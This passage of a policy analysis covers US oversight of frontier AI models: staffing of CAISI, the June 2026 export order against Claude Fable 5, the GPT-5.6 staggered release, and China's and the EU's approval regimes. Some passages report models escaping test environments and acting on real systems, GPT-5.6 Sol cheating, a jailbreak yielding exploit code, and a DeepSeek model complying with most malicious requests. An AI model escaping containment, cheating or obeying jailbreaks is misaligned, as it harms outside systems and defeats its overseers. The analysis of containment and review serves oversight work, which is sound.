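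Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators pay more than most agencies do, and it could do the same for CAISI. Raising the salaries of 40 specialists from $195,200 to $500,000 would cost about $12 million a year before benefits. That is more than CAISI's current budget but only about a seventh of an $84 million budget. The leading developers could still outbid CAISI for the best-known researchers, so it would have to rely partly on people who want to do public work for a few years.

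Kratsios proposed "tours of duty" for such people. Federal law already allows universities and many nonprofits to lend staff to an agency, and NIST accepts guest researchers. CAISI also leads a task force of experts from other agencies, and NIST says they may join CAISI's evaluations. These arrangements are quick to start and bring in up-to-date skills. But a borrowed specialist leaves after a year or two, often with knowledge that nobody else in the office has. IFP thinks such measures wouldn't be enough even for its limited version of CAISI.

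Contractors can do work that doesn't require an official's judgement. In October, Scale AI published a test of risks from AI in chemistry, developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government agencies can use the test instead of writing their own. As with private auditors, the government would have to exclude firms with a stake in the result.

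A larger option is a new research centre that the government funds and a private organisation runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. The nuclear weapons laboratories work in a similar way, and their staff don't have to fit the civil service pay scale. A national AI laboratory could employ the permanent testers while officials still made the decisions about release. It would probably take years to build, so it wouldn't help a reviewer that had to start work in 2027.

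The government could handle peaks like September's with a reserve of accredited contractors who have agreed to join a review at a few days' notice and already have their clearances and conflict-of-interest checks. Paying 32 reservists for two months a year costs far less than employing them full time. However, AI companies and auditors would need the same people most urgently in the same weeks.

### Secure testing is hard for everyone

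Testing a model can be dangerous even in an examiner's laboratory. In 2026, models got out of test environments at Irregular, a private security company that evaluates models, and at UK AISI, a government institute, and in both cases acted on real systems outside the test. OpenAI, a developer, also had a containment failure that year, in which Hugging Face was breached.

These incidents don't favour either government review or private audits. They happened even though UK AISI had far more money than CAISI and Irregular specialises in security, so supporters of either approach can't assume that the testers they prefer would keep a dangerous model contained.

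Hacking tests are especially difficult to contain. A tester wants to know whether a model could break into a real company, so the test needs realistic networks, working tools and often some way to download software. The model could escape the test through any outside connection, but if the tester removes them all, it may fail because it lacks an ordinary program that any criminal could download. Testers also switch off the safeguards that might stop the model from attacking a real target.

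A laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping copies of the software a model is likely to need, so that the model never has to reach the internet. A separate team can also try to escape from the environment before the test begins, as OpenAI's agents did before training resumed in October. Someone should watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it by hand. These measures take staff and equipment, which IFP's breakdown doesn't list separately. An agency with eight reviews open at once would need eight safe environments and people to watch them day and night.

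Congress could require anyone who tests a powerful model with its safeguards off to first pass an inspection of the test environment, much as American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Those rules cover both private and government laboratories. Government laboratories needed the scrutiny too, since one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax in 2014. Inspectors shouldn't work for the laboratory they inspect, so if CAISI ran the AI tests, another agency would have to inspect it.

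## How governments have used the power to hold back a model

Even a reviewer with enough staff and a secure laboratory can block models unfairly, for example by holding back one company's model while a rival sells an equally dangerous one. The United States has no law written for blocking AI models, but in June 2026 the government blocked two of them under an export law.

### The order against Fable 5

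On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order covered most foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees.

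Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were unavailable by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's older models remained available.

The letter didn't explain what the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says the company had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the government's side as the former White House adviser David Sacks told it. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make a working cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued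 the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic has an interest in these results, and the government hasn't published its own tests. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

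The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a clause that let those organisations' foreign employees use it too. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Some sources say the shutdown lasted 18 days, counting to the withdrawal, while others, such as De Mooy, say 19 because they count to the return of access.

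In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter doesn't define those conditions and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

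### Whether export law allowed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China. It had never before sent one that covered every foreigner.

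Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few named countries, such as Russia and China, which is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians. The other is a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Both grounds require an export. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The essay points out that regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and that the rules on foreigners inside the United States don't cover software in the form a computer runs. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can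 ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, as Anthropic has complained. The essay argues that this isn't enough, because the rules don't treat a finished program as source code even though someone can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the order "facially plausible" because some of a model's answers might count as information needed to build controlled cyber tools. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such use.

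Congress had also written a procedure into the statute. On June 18, four House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cites a requirement to consult other agencies and notify the public before controlling an emerging technology. A month later, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, had told a House committee that there was no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for the type of letter Commerce had sent.

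Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion complained that its Canadian teams had lost access, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. The government lifted the order a week later, before any court had ruled on it. Export law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a company that challenged the order would have had fewer legal arguments than a drug maker has against the FDA.

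### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

The government got a similar result with OpenAI without issuing an order. In late June it asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI agreed to start with "a small group of trusted partners" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026), and the restricted period lasted about two weeks. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this to become the normal way to release models.

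Two weeks is a short delay for a powerful model, and it may have been sensible given that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and was later involved in the Hugging Face attack. But nobody outside the government can tell whether such risks were the reason for the delay. De Mooy writes that the review had no defined start, grounds for extension or consequence if time ran out. By early August about 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, and the government hadn't published how it chose them. Approved banks can repair their software weeks before other banks.

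Officials have described their own role inconsistently. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve releases (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But Lutnick said he had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). The June executive order describes the route it sets out for companies as voluntary, yet when asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that route.

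In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that might explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed it.

### What June does and doesn't prove

The two cases show that an administration can stop or slow a release within hours, on evidence it doesn't publish, and that the company will probably comply before any court reviews the decision. They also show that an administration can treat similar models differently, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June.

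They don't prove that the administration was punishing Anthropic, though there are reasons to suspect it. Four months earlier, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. When the export order came out, Hegseth celebrated. On August 27 a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found it had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". But that ruling concerned a different decision by a different department. A Commerce official acting in good faith might also have wanted the model offline over the weekend after reading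 Amazon's report, and the government allowed it back online within three weeks.

Supporters of a review law often say that Congress should replace this improvised power with a proper one. They are probably right, but a statute may not be enough. The export power was already statutory, with a consultation procedure that Congress wrote, and in June Commerce avoided that procedure by choosing a faster kind of letter. If a new AI law had careful rules for ordinary reviews but a vague emergency clause, officials in a hurry could use the clause for everything.

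The June recall is also a poor guide to how a routine review would work. Commerce recalled a product that millions of people were already using, whereas a reviewer under the American AI Security Act would see the model before anyone depended on it. A fair comparison would be with a country that has run a regular approval system for some time.

### China's security assessment

China has run one since August 2023. Its rules on generative AI require a security assessment and official filing for any service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every general chatbot. The process has five steps:

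1. The company tests its service against a national standard, or hires a testing firm to do so.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account of its training data.
3. Provincial officials check the file and question the model themselves.
4. The central office in Beijing reviews the case and can ask for changes.
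5. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number, and the company can open the service to the public.

A company that only builds an app on somebody else's approved model can use a shorter registration with the provincial office.

The standard is far more specific than anything in the American bills. It lists 31 risks, and the company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. When the company draws 1,000 of these at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

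Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "core socialist values". They include inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image, and promoting terrorism and pornography. Most of the others concern discrimination, business secrets, privacy and other people's rights. The questions a model must refuse come only from the political and discrimination categories.

None of the 31 deals specifically with models designing biological weapons or escaping human control. A 2024 version of the requirements told developers to pay attention to such long-term dangers but included no test for them. A 90% pass mark would be too low for these dangers, since a model could pass while giving working weapon instructions in one of every ten requests. The government has published a separate safety framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but developers don't have to follow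 it.

In September 2025 CAISI used a common jailbreak to test a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot is legally available in China. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI works for a rival government, and it ran the downloadable version of the model without any filters the official service may use. Even so, if China's review system took misuse as seriously as it takes politics, the model would probably have been more resistant. The rules also don't cover research and internal use, and developers can publish weights abroad.

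The system can handle a large volume of applications. By the end of 2024 the regulator had approved 302 services, 238 of them in that year, and the total passed 600 in November 2025. So mandatory approval needn't halt an AI industry, and several of the world's strongest open-weight models come from companies that work under it. But most of those approvals are for modest commercial products, and checking whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable takes much less skill than finding out whether it can hack into a power company.

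The rules set no deadline for the whole process, and companies generally report that it takes several months. Companies that fail can't always find out why. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, so the staff asked their peers and guessed what to change. Publishing pass marks evidently doesn't make a process predictable if officials can also apply unpublished ones.

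### The European Union's powers

The European Union has no general approval requirement for general-purpose models. Developers decide when to release their models, but the law gives the European Commission powers to intervene.

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of knowing that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

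The Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025. It is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other leading Western developers signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They send the Commission a report on each model, normally by the time they release it, and promise not to proceed if they judge the risks unacceptable.

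They also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it looked early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Few qualified evaluators exist, so the second exception could apply often.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission acts, and can afterwards ask the EU's courts to suspend or annul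 the decision.

The Commission doesn't appear to have publicly used these powers against any developer. They are only four months old, so it's too early to say whether the Commission would be willing to withdraw a popular American model, particularly with Washington objecting to European technology rules. A weakness in the design is that the Commission may not receive the report until the day the model is released, which is too late if the developer is publishing the weights.

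Europe has one older case that resembles Fable 5. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. As in the Fable 5 case, the regulator acted suddenly, without a hearing first. The ban was arguably an overreaction, and it lasted longer than the Fable 5 shutdown. But the regulator published its order and its reasons, and within two weeks it published a list of changes OpenAI had to make to get the ban lifted. OpenAI made enough of them for the service to return on April 28.

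| | Fable 5 order | GPT-5.6 request | China's assessment | EU powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | Detailed, but officials can ask for more | General duties, with detail in the Code |
| Written reasons | None that identified the danger | None published | Unclear in practice | Required |
| Deadline | None | None | None for the whole process | None needed for release, because developers don't wait |
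| Challenge | In court, on limited grounds | Hard, since there was no order | Possible in theory under general administrative law | EU courts |
| Main concern | Hacking | Hacking | Political and harmful content | Weapons, loss of control, hacking, manipulation |

### Which safeguards would have helped

Published criteria would have mattered most in June. Anthropic, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks as one such criterion. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on how far it goes beyond existing tools, because an older and weaker model could do the same work.

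Comparing a new model with existing tools is useful but could become an excuse. If each model is slightly more dangerous than the last, none will look much worse than what is already available, even though the tenth may be far worse than the first. A law should therefore also set a fixed limit, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of defended network, and let the government act when a model exceeds it, regardless of what competitors are selling.

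Providing written reasons takes little effort. If part of the evidence is classified, the government can give the company an unclassified summary and show the rest to a judge. De Mooy adds that every review should end in one of a short list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. This would prevent the government from leaving a model's release undecided, as it did with GPT-5.6. She also wants the law to penalize the reviewing agency if it stops publishing its yearly figures. The agency would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could make its authority expire.

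Deadlines are more contentious, because somebody has to bear the risk if a review is unfinished when the deadline passes. De Mooy's release-by-default rule suits hosted models better than published weights, which nobody can recall.

Companies and safety advocates disagree about who should have to go to court first. Winning in court can take a long time. Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the Pentagon's action, while the Fable 5 dispute was over in less than three weeks. A right of appeal that takes six months is of little use if the model is out of date by then, so the law needs to give the judge a deadline too.

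June might have gone differently under a statute with these rules that let Commerce restrict a released model for five days on its own authority and required a judge's approval after that. In this scenario, Commerce sends Anthropic the Amazon report with its order on June 12, and the order covers only finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the weekend, CAISI gives the same prompts to other models. If Haiku 4.5 writes the same exploit code, the judge probably refuses to extend the order on June 17. Programmers have then lost one function for five days, while other users, such as doctors and translators, are unaffected. But if the government shows the judge classified evidence that the jailbreak unlocks much more, the restriction continues, and Anthropic at least knows what it has to fix.

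Officials would say, sometimes rightly, that five days is too short to evaluate a complicated jailbreak. The judge could give them longer if they had found something alarming. A worse problem is that if Anthropic's filters had failed, it might not be able to limit the order to one function. It would then have to switch off the whole model, as it did in June, but this time a hearing would be a few days away.

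### Is pre-approval a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from speaking, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts are very hostile to prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claims about national security.

Opponents of pre-approval say that requiring an official to approve a model before its release is a restraint of this kind. A model consists largely of information, it produces text, and people use it to learn and to write. The developer also makes choices about what the model will say, much as an editor does. If officials can hold back a model, they can demand changes to its opinions as a condition of approval.

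This fear is plausible, since political content is a central part of China's test. The American government also cares about the political slant of models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only models they consider ideologically neutral.

The reply is that a review law regulates what a model can do, such as break into a hospital's network, rather than the opinions it expresses. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 2001 in a case about a program for copying encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting the program on a website because the order was aimed at what the program did when run. Courts also haven't settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, to treat a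 chatbot's words as protected speech.

This reply works well for hacking, where an agent carries out the attack, but less well for biological weapons, where the text itself is dangerous. Courts have sometimes accepted restraints even on text. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. AI capabilities tend to spread in roughly the same way through open-weight models.

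A review law would therefore have a better chance in court if it kept to a short list of physical and digital dangers and forbade reviewers to consider a model's lawful opinions. Its procedure would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films because its procedures didn't protect speech adequately. It held that a film censor must decide within a short fixed period, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. It also required courts to rule promptly.

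If judges treated models like films, the American AI Security Act's time limit would help it survive a legal challenge, but they might strike down a clause that let the NSA block a model without going to court. An open-ended licensing law would be harder to defend. If judges treated models like medicines or machinery, the government would have much more freedom to restrict them. The question won't be settled until a case reaches the higher courts, and the Fable 5 dispute ended before it got that far.

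Due process is a separate constitutional protection, and it applies even if a model isn't speech. The government normally has to give notice and a hearing before it takes away someone's property or business. Courts let it act first in an emergency, as when it seizes rotten food, so long as a hearing follows. A company whose model is offline for 18 days, with no hearing and no statement of the danger, has a reasonable due process complaint. But a law that allowed immediate action followed by a quick hearing would probably be constitutional.

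### Whether auditors keep politics out

Private auditors would make it harder for a president to hurt a developer, since an independent firm would have to put its name to a false report and other experts could attack it. But somebody has to license the auditors, and politicians could use that power to put pressure on them. American universities provide a recent example. Private accreditors decide whether a university is good enough for its students to receive federal aid, and the Education Department decides which accreditors to recognize. In June 2025, during the administration's dispute with Columbia University, the department told Columbia's accreditor that the university had broken antidiscrimination law and so no longer met the accreditor's standards. Within weeks the accreditor formally warned Columbia that its accreditation might be in jeopardy. Trump had recently ordered the department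 to act against accreditors it considered failing, so the accreditor had reason to worry about its own position.

Columbia kept its accreditation, and the involvement of a private accreditor slowed the process and put more of it on the record. An AI developer might not have as much time as Columbia had. Its auditor would also be more vulnerable to government pressure than a university accreditor, because an audit firm with two or three large clients and one federal licence can't survive long without the licence.

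Favouritism towards a company is harder to notice than hostility, and auditors are more useful against it. If a licensed firm reports a grave danger in writing, an official who is friendly with the developer can't easily claim ignorance. The Commerce Department, which would license auditors under the FRONTIER Act, has faced accusations of favouritism over chips. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated an Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers got in touch, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

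Congress could make the licensing power harder to misuse. It could give the power to a bipartisan board instead of a single official, and allow the board to revoke a licence only for listed failures and after a hearing. Unless there was evidence of fraud, a firm that lost its licence could keep working until a court had heard its appeal. Licensing several firms would also be safer than licensing one, because intimidating five auditors is harder than replacing the only one.

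None of this would have protected Anthropic in June, because Commerce didn't need an auditor's report to send its letter. Auditors reduce political abuse only if the law also limits what officials can do without them. That means narrowing older powers, such as export control, at least for models that have been through the new process. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill have pointed out that if the auditor then misses something, the government may have no other way to stop the model. A reasonable compromise is to keep the older powers but attach the same conditions to them, so that officials have to give reasons and face a judge within days whichever law they use.
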